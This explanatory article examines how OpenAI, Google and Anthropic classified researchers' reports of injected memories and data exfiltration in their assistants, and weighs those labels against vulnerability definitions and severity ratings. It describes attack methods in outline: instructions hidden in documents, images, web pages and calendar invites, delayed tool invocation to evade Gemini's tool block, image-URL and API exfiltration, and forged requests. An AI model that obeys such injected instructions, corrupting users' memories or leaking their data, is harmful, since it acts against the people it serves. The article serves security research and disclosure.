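# How AI vendors classify reports of injected memories: safety issue, abuse risk or security vulnerability

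## Assistant memory, injected memories and the handling of a report

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini keep notes about their users and use those notes in later conversations. Vendors call this memory, and it saves users from repeating themselves. But if an outsider can use a web page or shared document to add a false note, that note can keep influencing answers long after the user has closed the page or document.

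Security researchers have reported injected memories to vendors since 2024, and the two groups often disagree about what kind of problem this is. OpenAI closed a May 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue", and Google classified a similar report as an abuse risk. The label affects which team looks at the problem, how urgently, and whether the researcher gets paid.

### How assistant memory works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its 2026 post on how the feature developed. At first, the model saved short entries during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember an upcoming trip.

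ChatGPT saves memories through a tool, a function that the model calls by producing text in a set form and that OpenAI's software then carries out. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, described the tool soon after launch. Rehberger had got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before each conversation, and found a tool named "bio" in it. When a user mentions liking cookies and asks ChatGPT to remember it, the model calls the tool, the software stores a line of text, and the notice "Memory updated" appears with the reply. Clicking the notice shows what was stored.

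In this design, the software recalls stored entries by adding them to the system prompt, so they are already in the model's input when the user types the first message of a new conversation. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 study by the security company Tenable, describes the same arrangement. The model can therefore treat an entry as an instruction just as easily as a fact. Tenable's harmless example is a stored request for emojis in responses, which ChatGPT takes into account whatever the user asks about next.

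Deleting a chat also does not delete the memories saved from it, as OpenAI warned in its original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A user who reads a suspicious document, gets a strange answer and deletes the chat may still have a saved memory that came from the document.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds up memory from past chats without being asked to remember. A new architecture built on that process followed in 2026 (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, 4 June 2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the old list of separate entries as "legacy saved memories", which some users can switch back to. The newer version shows users a summary, which OpenAI says may omit things that ChatGPT can draw on, so a false memory is harder to rule out by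 inspection. The reports that researchers sent to OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 all predate the new architecture.

Gemini's counterpart is saved information. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can add entries on a settings page, now under the heading "Personal context", or ask Gemini in a chat to remember something. They can edit or delete the entries on the same page. Gemini usually marks replies that used them, though Google cautions that the marking is sometimes wrong.

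### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, stored memories, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which sentences carry authority. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the assistant will read on a user's behalf, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The attacker does not need access to the user's account. Tenable demonstrated that a comment under a blog post can be enough.

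Rehberger tried to inject entries into ChatGPT's memory in three ways. A Google document that the user referred to in the chat worked, and so did an uploaded image. Web browsing failed at first because ChatGPT fetched the page but did not call the memory tool. He eventually got browsing to work too, but only some of the time, and concluded that OpenAI was probably relying on the model's judgement there rather than a hard rule.

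Vendors have added other defences. Tenable found that ChatGPT opens web pages through a second, more limited model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories. Gemini generally refuses to call sensitive tools while it handles untrusted content, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Researchers got around both defences in a similar way, by having the assistant leave text in the conversation that the main model later acted on as if it were a legitimate part of the exchange. In the Gemini case, the user had to send a further message before anything was saved to memory. An ordinary one-word reply was enough, but the requirement still affects how likely the attack is to work.

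Prefilled prompts are closely related but do not quite fit the definition. A link can open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the instruction arrives as the user's message even though the user never wrote it. Microsoft's security researchers found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons, whose prompts requested a summary and also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days they collected about 50 such prompts from 31 organisations in 14 industries, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026). The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reported that the targets included Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Success varied by platform and over time.

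This is the main evidence of memory injection outside demonstrations, and it looks more like aggressive marketing than espionage. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the people demonstrating the technique are still primarily researchers. His statement is consistent with this evidence if he means the more damaging uses.

### The memory write, the recall and the sending of data

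An attack on assistant memory has up to three steps, and much of the later argument between researchers and vendors is about which step contains the flaw.

- **The memory write.** The assistant adds, changes or deletes an entry because of text that the user did not write or intend as an instruction.
- **The recall.** The altered memory enters the model's input in a later conversation and affects the answer. The attacker need not be involved any more. In the demonstration in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, the user had to share a malicious file only once for the effect to carry over into new chats.
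- **The sending of data.** This step is optional. The assistant passes information to a server that the attacker controls, through what security people call an exfiltration channel. One common channel is an image address: the assistant displays an image from the attacker's server, and the address it requests has the user's data written into it.

Rehberger's timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* begins in April 2023, a year before ChatGPT's memory launched, with a report to OpenAI that images could be used to send data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that December with url_safe, which checks whether ChatGPT may display a given address, though at first it protected only the web version. The "Summarize with AI" prompts, by contrast, try to save a memory that the assistant will later recall, and they can succeed without sending any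 data out.

In June 2024 Rehberger reported a chain that combined all three. A website planted a memory containing a standing instruction, and from then on ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server in every new conversation. Without the planted memory, the leak would have ended with the chat in which it began.

The right fix depends on which step is considered the flaw. If it is sending the data, closing the image channel fixes it, and the false memory that remains is a nuisance. If it is saving the false memory, closing the channel does little to help, and the remedy is something like Rehberger's proposal that the assistant ask the user before it saves anything. A vendor could also place the flaw earlier, in the model's tendency to follow instructions from a web page. Tenable expects no systematic fix for that in the near future, so a vendor who takes this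 view has a reason to treat the whole matter as a known limitation of language models. OpenAI's September 2024 fix closed the channel but still allowed false memories to be saved.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security teams sort harm to data under three properties, and each has a plain example in assistant memory.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, so it fails when an attacker obtains a user's stored memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes such a case, which the company reported to OpenAI in December 2024. A comment on a web page could cause ChatGPT to store new memories and reveal existing ones.

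Integrity means that only authorised people can change the data. It fails when a document causes the assistant to store a falsehood about the user. In Rehberger's Gemini demonstration, the assistant stored the wrong age for him and repeated it when he asked.

Availability means that the data is there when its owner needs it. It fails when an injected instruction wipes the store, and Rehberger found that a simple injection could delete every memory that ChatGPT held. (This is arguably an integrity failure too, since nobody authorised the deletion.)

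Data theft is the easiest of these to recognise as a security problem. A false memory is harder to recognise because nothing has leaked and the user sees only an assistant making a mistake, which assistants do anyway. Rehberger objects to the "Model Safety Issue" label on grounds of data integrity. An outsider changed data in the user's profile, and he considers that a security vulnerability whatever the model was doing at the time.

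### The life of a report

Researchers who find such a problem generally follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately, give it time to investigate and preferably fix the problem, and only then publish. Rehberger, who uses the older term "responsible disclosure", says he always gives companies notice before he publishes. The researcher decides when to report the problem and usually when to publish, while the vendor makes most of the decisions in between.

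Submitting a report can itself be difficult. Tenable's log of its December 2024 report to OpenAI begins on 23 December with a request for a security contact. An automatic reply directed Tenable to Bugcrowd, the outside platform that receives reports for OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays researchers for eligible findings. Tenable answered that it could not use the platform, for a reason not recorded in the log. On 30 December OpenAI called the bounty "the only way for us to assist you". A member of staff then confirmed that Tenable had been writing to the correct address, and Tenable sent the full report that day.

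The report then goes to **triage**, where staff at the vendor, or at a platform working for it, decide whether it is valid and what kind of problem it describes. The **label** they choose determines how the report is handled afterwards. For example, OpenAI's "Model Safety Issue" label covers problems of model behaviour that its security bounty does not treat as discrete, fixable bugs, so a report given this label immediately leaves the security track.

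The **severity rating** usually reflects how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Google rated the Gemini report low on both. Reporters also publish their own ratings, which are easy to confuse with the vendor's. The "Medium" on Tenable's advisory is Tenable's rating, and its log contains no label or rating from OpenAI.

The vendor then decides whether to fix the problem or close the report, and that decision is not always final. Google noted in its ticket that the product team might still decide to fix the Gemini problem. A fix can also be inadequate. Tenable told OpenAI about the pre-filled links described above in April 2025. According to the log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, a fix reached 1% of users a week later and all users by 30 April. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted, and OpenAI asked more questions.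 In the case of the December report, OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable then asked for a status update six times by mid-March, and its log contains no answer.

The vendor decides whether a report qualifies for a reward under the bounty's rules. Researchers can normally choose whether to publish, but accepting a bounty's terms can restrict that choice. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes a report to OpenAI about data leaking between users, not about memory. By his own unverified account, OpenAI's programme reopened and validated the report, gave it the top priority grade and paid $2,000, but OpenAI withheld approval for him to publish the details. Tenable, which had not used the bounty platform, published its advisory on the memory problem while it was still unpatched.

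### Main reports, May 2024 to 2026

Radware submitted its report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the report's dates. The 2026 entry is published research on several vendors' products and is not based on any single vendor's triage decision.

| Date | Vendor | Reporter | Label or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Embrace The Red | "Model Safety Issue"; closed |
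| June 2024 | OpenAI | Embrace The Red | No label published; exfiltration fix in September 2024 |
| December 2024 | Google | Embrace The Red | Abuse-related risk; low likelihood, low impact |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Tenable | No OpenAI label in the log; unpatched when Tenable published |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Radware | No label in SecurityWeek's account; fix on 16 December 2025 |
| February 2026 | Several, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Microsoft's security researchers | Microsoft's own term: "AI Recommendation Poisoning" |

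## When a false memory counts as a security vulnerability

### Rehberger's report of May 2024

Johann Rehberger reported injected memories to OpenAI in May 2024, about a month after ChatGPT's memory feature launched. He claimed that text from an untrusted source could make ChatGPT call its memory tool. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and published no reasons.

Rehberger's simplest demonstration used a connected document. OpenAI had just let users bring Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive files into a chat. Rehberger put a short list of things to remember in a Google document, then referred to the document in a conversation. He reported on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories when he started a new chat. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the problem a vulnerability in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories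 into Its Data* (2024), but did not discuss OpenAI's label. A reader's comment under his post quotes press coverage of the false memories, which were that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

Web pages were a less reliable way to inject memories than documents and images. Rehberger got ChatGPT to save a memory two or three times by having the page also request something that ChatGPT often agreed to do, and a few more times with an instruction that took effect only in a later turn. It seemed to him that OpenAI had quietly added a partial defence for browsing, and he did not understand why documents and images had none.

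Rehberger could delete the whole memory store or plant dozens of false memories at once. An attentive user could spot a change from the "Memory updated" notice, but only after ChatGPT had made it. Rehberger also warned that ChatGPT sometimes called tools at random, with no attacker involved.

He suggested that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted content, or at least show the user what it is about to do and let them decide. He also suggested that it always ask before deleting everything, and that OpenAI cap the number of memories ChatGPT saves at once.

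Rehberger wanted to know why the vendor had closed the report. He objected that the flaw compromised the integrity of the stored memories and of every later conversation that draws on them, and wrote that it had nothing to do with "model safety".

### OpenAI's "Model Issues" rules

OpenAI's label matches the "Model Issues" passage in its bug bounty rules. In a copy of the rules from 14 November 2025, OpenAI says that model safety issues fit poorly in a bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It therefore directs people to a separate feedback form, so that its researchers can use the reports to improve the model.

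OpenAI's bug bounty excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service".

Both sentences are older than ChatGPT's memory. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted them when the programme opened in 2023. Since OpenAI was using the same words in 2023 and in late 2025, they very probably applied in May 2024 too. (In 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty.)

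OpenAI's list of excluded examples includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It also includes getting the model to say bad things, write malicious code, or pretend to reveal secrets or run programs. In all of these, the person who types the prompt is normally the person who sees the result. None of the examples involves a stranger changing data in someone else's account.

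The passage is also about whether a report belongs in the bounty, which is separate from whether the flaw is a vulnerability. A vendor could accept that a flaw is a vulnerability, fix it and pay nothing. OpenAI makes the two questions hard to separate because it asks researchers to communicate about vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd but forbids them to report model issues there. OpenAI's contact file for security researchers lists the Bugcrowd page first and an email address as an alternative. According to Rehberger, OpenAI did not consider his finding a security vulnerability at all.

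### Formal definitions of a vulnerability

The security field has fairly settled definitions to test that position against. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue that gives known vulnerabilities their identifiers, and authorises vendors, researchers and others to assign them. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...", with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also includes "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

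A memory write by an outsider meets the first half if a false entry counts as harm to integrity, and the second if ChatGPT has at least an implicit policy that outsiders may not edit a user's memories. Such a policy probably exists, since OpenAI gives users controls for inspecting, deleting and switching off their memories and gives document authors none.

Some of the more detailed rules also favour Rehberger. Assigners must not decide for or against an identifier solely because a product uses AI. They should assign one whether or not a fix is available. If they cannot decide clearly after a reasonable effort, they should lean towards assigning it.

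OpenAI would have a better argument under the rule on imperfect defences. Under that rule, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. ChatGPT's tendency not to save memories while browsing looks like such a technique, so OpenAI could describe Rehberger's occasional success with web pages as a bypass rather than a vulnerability. That argument would not apply to documents and images, where he found no defence to bypass.

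This does not mean that OpenAI broke a CVE rule in 2024. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, which still applied in May of that year, did not strictly define a vulnerability and left most decisions to the assigners. An assigner should treat an issue as a vulnerability if it found that the issue violated a product's security policy, and could do so if a report merely showed a negative impact. An assigner could not give an identifier to a flaw in a service that it did not own and that customers did not control. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so no outside assigner could have overruled OpenAI by giving the flaw an identifier.

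The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) replaced that version on 8 August 2024, three months after the programme's board approved them. The current rules allow identifiers for services that exist only on a vendor's servers. If the CNA with the best claim to a publicly disclosed flaw declines to act, a higher body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists, so a vendor's refusal is no longer necessarily final.

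The international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), similarly defines a vulnerability as behaviour or a set of conditions in a product or service that violates a written or implied security policy. A flaw in a model's behaviour can therefore qualify, whether or not the vendor has a fix. The standard adds that vulnerabilities often result from failing to handle untrusted input securely, and it includes design oversights among the causes. The wording may change, as the Institute for Standardization of Serbia has listed the standard as due for revision since September 2025.

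MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a separate catalogue of weaknesses, the kinds of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. MITRE files it under command injection, a long-established family of software flaws in which a program treats data as a command. MITRE lists "Modify Application Data" as a possible harm to integrity, but says the extent depends on the application.

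A saved memory is application data, so this fits Rehberger's finding well. However, MITRE warns that the root cause of indirect prompt injection may be a different weakness, namely building prompts from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. The entry therefore supports the view that some weakness was present but does not establish which one. MITRE published it only in November 2024, so OpenAI's triage staff could not have consulted it in May.

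### A reconstruction of the argument for closure

OpenAI's reasoning has to be inferred. The following argument is a reconstruction based on the bounty rules, and OpenAI has not endorsed it:

1. ChatGPT saved the memories because the model decided to call the memory tool, so the write was model behaviour.
2. Model behaviour of this kind has no discrete fix.
3. The report showed no security impact beyond the content of prompts and responses.

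If all three conditions hold, the report falls outside the security bounty and should go to the people who study and train the model.

A memory write can be both model behaviour and a vulnerability, since the CVE Program and ISO/IEC both include behaviour in their definitions of a vulnerability. In this case, the write also depended on OpenAI's software. The model only produced text, which the software read and acted on by changing the user's stored data. OpenAI had also chosen to keep the memory tool available while a stranger's document was in the chat, which is an ordinary software design decision.

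The security team should care about a model's bad judgement when a stranger can cause it on purpose. OpenAI could reply that the feature is designed to let the model decide what to remember. If a user shares a travel itinerary and is pleased that ChatGPT remembers the trip, the software is working as intended. On this view, it is also working as intended when the document contains an instruction to remember something false, and the model has just judged badly. This is a decent argument for also sending the report to the team that trains the model.

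Rehberger's suggestions are the obvious objection to the claim that there is no discrete fix. Having ChatGPT ask before it deletes everything, or capping the number of memories it saves at once, requires a software change but not a research breakthrough.

Other vendors do ship fixes for individual prompt injection flaws. A flaw in GitLab's software development platform let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's tracker. It affected releases before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, according to the February 2025 record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Another GCVE record, from October 2026, describes a GitLab flaw that could let crafted content enter an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names. GitLab fixed both flaws in numbered releases. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre,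 lists 29 recorded vulnerabilities under MITRE's prompt injection entry.

The best reply is that such fixes close particular routes but leave the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before. MITRE accepts that a model often cannot tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one. It adds that, because a model can respond differently each time, confirming that a dangerous behaviour is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring. With a hard block, the user with the itinerary would also lose a useful memory or face a confirmation box that people soon learn to click without reading.

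That reply is right about prompt injection in general, but Rehberger reported one consequence of it, and a vendor can stop a document from writing to memory without first solving the general problem. OpenAI's own security staff have also treated prompt injection as part of their job. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it an unsolved security problem when discussing Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI built around ChatGPT. The defences he listed in October 2025 are ordinary security measures against a problem that has no complete fix. They include systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns and a mode in which ChatGPT works without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025).

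**There was no security impact.** This premise probably mattered most. A month after the first report, Rehberger submitted a second one in which ChatGPT sent a user's conversations to an outside server, and OpenAI closed that route in September 2024. The main thing he had added was proof that data left the account. (The leak also had a discrete fix, though, so the second premise fits this history too.)

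The May report showed an effect that anyone with a test account could check. ChatGPT stored entries that the user had not asked for, displayed them in the settings and used them in a new conversation. If the bounty's phrase "directly verifiable" means that staff can reproduce the effect, the report seems to qualify.

OpenAI could defend the premise in two ways. First, ChatGPT adds memories to the system prompt, so a false memory is prompt content, which the bounty excludes. Second, under the CVE rules, conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, and here the planted facts were silly, the user was notified and could delete them, and the attacker gained neither access nor information.

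The textual defence is weak because OpenAI wrote the exclusion before ChatGPT had memory, when a bad prompt could not carry over into later chats this way. The argument from harm is better, but it is mostly about how serious the flaw is. Researchers plant silly facts to demonstrate a route, and an attacker could use the same route to plant a false medical history or a standing instruction to recommend a particular company. The CVE rules also give "another violation of security policy" as an example of a security impact, so a flaw can qualify even if the attacker gains no access or information.

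Rehberger has the better case under these definitions, at least for documents and images. The reconstructed argument is a fair reason for OpenAI to involve the people who train the model, but a much weaker reason to deny that the flaw is a vulnerability.

### Five ways a memory can change

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE identifiers for software built around the Erlang programming language, requires a flaw to meet four conditions: it is in a released product, an outside attacker can realistically trigger it, it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it breaks the security model that the product is supposed to enforce. The table applies these conditions and OpenAI's bounty wording to five cases with roughly the same result but different causes, which makes the boundary easier to see. The verdicts are an interpretation, and neither organisation has ruled on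 these cases in this form.

| Cause of the change | Outside attacker? | Vulnerability under the test? | Covered by the bounty wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types a false fact | No | No | No |
| The model invents a memory unprompted | No | No | No |
| A web page causes the write | Yes | Yes, if outsiders may not decide what ChatGPT remembers | Disputed |
| A forged browser request causes the write | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the request works as reported |
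| A web page deletes all memories | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but with a stronger case for inclusion |

A user who gives ChatGPT the wrong birthday is changing their own data, which they are entitled to do. A prefilled link can look the same, because a false fact written by a stranger arrives as the user's message. The channel through which an instruction arrives is therefore poor evidence of who wrote it.

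When the model invents a memory, the stored data is wrong and nobody authorised the change, so integrity suffers in a loose sense. But there is no attacker, and nobody can exploit an error they cannot cause. "Model safety issue" or simply "product defect" is a reasonable label for this case.

Random writes make triage harder because a single unexpected memory could be the model's invention or the result of an attack. Repeating the test helps, and MITRE recommends running it several times because model behavior varies. If every bullet point in a document turns up in memory, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

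**A web page causes the write.** Most of the dispute is about this case and similar ones involving documents and images. Whether they count as vulnerabilities depends on the security model ChatGPT is supposed to enforce, which OpenAI has not spelled out. That security model cannot require users to approve every entry, because ChatGPT's newer background process builds up memory without being asked. It also cannot bar all outside content from memory, because then the itinerary would be a security incident.

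A more plausible rule is that outsiders may supply information but may not decide what ChatGPT remembers. A person can usually apply this rule by reading the document. Software applies it much less reliably because information and instructions arrive as the same kind of text. Some reports will be hard to classify, but Rehberger's was not, because his document consisted of instructions to remember things.

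**A forged browser request causes the write.** In October 2025 the security company LayerX reported a different way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. It relies on cross-site request forgery, an old type of web attack that takes advantage of the fact that browsers automatically attach a user's login credentials to requests. The attack works as follows:

1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT and clicks a link to a malicious page.
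2. The page causes the browser to send a request to ChatGPT, and the browser attaches the user's credentials.
3. ChatGPT treats the request as the user's own, and the attacker's instructions end up in memory.
4. The instructions take effect the next time the user asks ChatGPT for something.

In LayerX's demonstration, a user later asked ChatGPT for help with programming, and ChatGPT's reply included code that would fetch a program from the attacker's server. ChatGPT attached a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss.

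According to LayerX, the flaw affects ChatGPT users in any browser but is more dangerous in Atlas, where users are logged in by default. In LayerX's own tests against 103 real attacks from the web, Atlas stopped 5.8%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. Those figures concern the chance that a user lands on a malicious page.

LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw and withheld the technical details from the public. Its post contains no reply from OpenAI, and Stuckey's comments in Fortune predate the report. The missing details matter for classification. If the forged request writes directly to the memory store, the model has no part in the write. If the request submits a prompt that the model then acts on, the model is involved, but the flaw is still that ChatGPT accepted a request the user never made. In either case, a website can make a discrete fix by checking that such requests come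 from its own pages.

This case also raises a problem for the argument for closing the May 2024 report. Most security teams would readily call a forged request that plants instructions in a user's account a vulnerability. If the planted instructions are a security impact there, they are also one when a document plants them. OpenAI could answer that the forged request is a flaw because it defeats the login check, regardless of what it writes. But then its argument would rest only on how the instructions were planted, and no longer on the claim that a false memory does no security harm.

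**A web page deletes all memories.** The case for closing the report is weakest here. The CVE rules list reduced availability as an example of a security impact. The loss is also hard to describe as a problem with the content of a response, because stored data is gone. Asking the user before deleting memories would be a simple remedy. Rehberger demonstrated deletion in his post, but he described his report only as showing that untrusted data could trigger the memory tool, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considered deletion separately before it chose the label.

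### Anthropic's reversal in October 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic gave the same label to Rehberger's report about data theft. Anthropic had recently allowed Claude's code tool, a closed-off environment where the assistant writes and runs programs, to make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited requests to a short list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which developers' programs use to access Claude.

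Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which instructions in a malicious document tell Claude to copy private data into a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account instead of the user's. In the demonstration, the data was the user's most recent conversation, which Claude could retrieve through its new ability to search past chats. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until Rehberger found a version that it followed.

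Rehberger submitted the report on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed it an hour later as out of scope, explaining that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries.

His distinction sorts the five memory cases well, since only the last three involve an attacker. It needs refining to account for jailbreaks, which are also deliberate but which OpenAI treats as a safety matter. Memory injection differs from a typical jailbreak because an outsider is acting against the account holder, rather than the account holder acting against the vendor's rules.

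Anthropic soon changed its position. In an update of 30 October, Rehberger wrote that the company had confirmed that such data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic attributed the mistake to a "process hiccup". This account is Rehberger's, though TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* gives the same sequence.

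Anthropic could have defended the closure on different grounds. Its documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Under the current CVE rules, assigners may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently documented and widely known. But they should treat a default as a vulnerability if it behaves surprisingly or enables direct exploitation. Rehberger's complaint fits the second rule because a user could easily take "Package managers only" to mean that private data can't be sent anywhere else.

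The reversal is a limited precedent for memory injection. Data left the user's account, so the report resembles Rehberger's second report to OpenAI more than his first, and Anthropic might still class a document that only plants a false memory as a safety issue. The episode does suggest that triage staff can apply that label too readily when a report involves prompt injection, since Anthropic miscategorized a demonstrated theft of data within an hour.

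Bringing the report into scope did not immediately close the route either. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, to a similar attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. The attack again used Anthropic's API and an attacker's own account. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated it in a piece also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and then uploaded a file that contained hidden instructions.

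## How vendors rate the severity of an injected memory

Classifying an injected memory as a vulnerability doesn't determine how serious it is. Google considered Johann Rehberger's December 2024 report about Gemini minor and publicly explained why, which OpenAI had not done for his May 2024 report.

### Google's "Low/Low" rating

Google classed the report as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* quotes Google's statement to the news site Ars Technica. Google rated the likelihood low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, by phishing or some other means, and then into triggering the text the document had injected. It rated the impact low because Gemini's memory "has limited impact on a user session". It added that the attack was not "a scalable, specific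 vector of abuse".

The point about scale makes most sense given the abuse label. A team that handles abuse presumably spends much of its time on problems like spam and scams, which do damage by reaching many people. It would give low priority to an attack that takes separate effort for each victim, even if the attack hurt each one badly.

### How much the user has to do

The likelihood judgement depends on a trick that Rehberger calls delayed tool invocation. Gemini blocked sensitive tools only during the turn in which the untrusted document entered the conversation. So Rehberger wrote a document that got Gemini to include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user replied with a particular word. The summary ended with an offer to say more. When the user answered, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request.

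Google had known about the technique for over a year. Rehberger found it in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called, and reported it that month. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how he used the same delay to get past a block on the Workspace extension, which gives the assistant access to a user's email and documents. Google told him it was tracking the issue.

Google is right that the user has to act twice, and Rehberger himself compares the attack to phishing. But a phishing victim usually does something unwise, such as typing a password into a strange site, while here the user asks for a summary, one of Gemini's main uses, and then answers a question. The trigger words in the demonstration included both "yes" and "no", so either answer triggered the attack. Rehberger thought it was "probably not that difficult" to keep a user talking.

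"Low likelihood" could mean that few users will upload a document that an attacker has prepared. That was surely true in December 2024, when only paying subscribers had the memory feature. It could also mean that the attack will probably fail even after a user uploads such a document, but there is little evidence on this. Rehberger showed that the attack can work, but neither he nor Google published figures on how often it does. A careful user could notice the attack because the conditional instruction appears in the summary, though Rehberger expects this to get harder as responses grow longer.

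### Harm to one user

Google measured impact per session, which seems a poor fit for a feature meant to carry information into later sessions. A false entry might change each conversation only slightly but still do a fair amount of damage over a year.

Google may have meant the weaker claim that saved information only slightly influences Gemini's answers. Rehberger's demonstration is consistent with that. Gemini stored a wrong age for the user, which it later repeated, and otherwise only a nickname, a taste for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat.

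A Slashdot reader gave a better example of harm. Suppose Gemini has a false memory that the user is 102 and gives medical advice for someone of that age. The user could look up the advice and find it confirmed, because the reference material would not show that Gemini had based it on the wrong age.

Rehberger replied on Embrace The Red that the impact on an individual user can be significant, whatever the overall risk. He compared false memories to memory corruption in ordinary software, and suggested that an assistant with corrupted memories might withhold information, avoid certain subjects or misinform the user, though he had not demonstrated the first two in Gemini. He credited Google for the notice Gemini displays when it saves a memory, but suspected that many users would ignore it.

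Google seems to have been thinking about Gemini's users as a whole, while Rehberger was thinking about the person whose memory is now wrong. A rating based on likelihood and impact can reflect both concerns, because a rare attack that badly hurts its victims can be rated low for likelihood and high for impact. Google rated both low, so Rehberger's objection does count against its impact rating.

Impact also depends on what else the assistant can do. In his earlier post about delayed tool invocation, Rehberger considered the effect on Gemini limited because Google had closed a route for sending data out through images. He predicted that the impact would be high if someone found another way to leak data or if Google added an extension that could write data. The memory tool can write data, but only to the assistant's notes about the user, not to the user's email or files. Google's low impact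 rating therefore depended partly on its other defences continuing to work.

### An independent assessment of Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, came to a much more alarming conclusion about Gemini as a whole. They adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars, to the people who use AI assistants. After working out what a user has to lose and who might attack, they scored each threat in three steps:

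1. **Impact** is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Each has a five-step scale from negligible to critical. A loss of less than $100 is minor, for example, and a loss of more than $10,000 is critical.
2. **Likelihood** is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".
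3. **Risk** comes from a grid that combines the two, with grades from very low to critical.

They applied this to 14 scenarios on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. In most demonstrations, the attacker hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. The user then asked Gemini about upcoming meetings or recent emails, and often triggered the attack by thanking it.

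| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows of the user's home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on a boiler; switching lights on or off; finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the user's phone |
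| Low | Disinformation through permanent memory poisoning |

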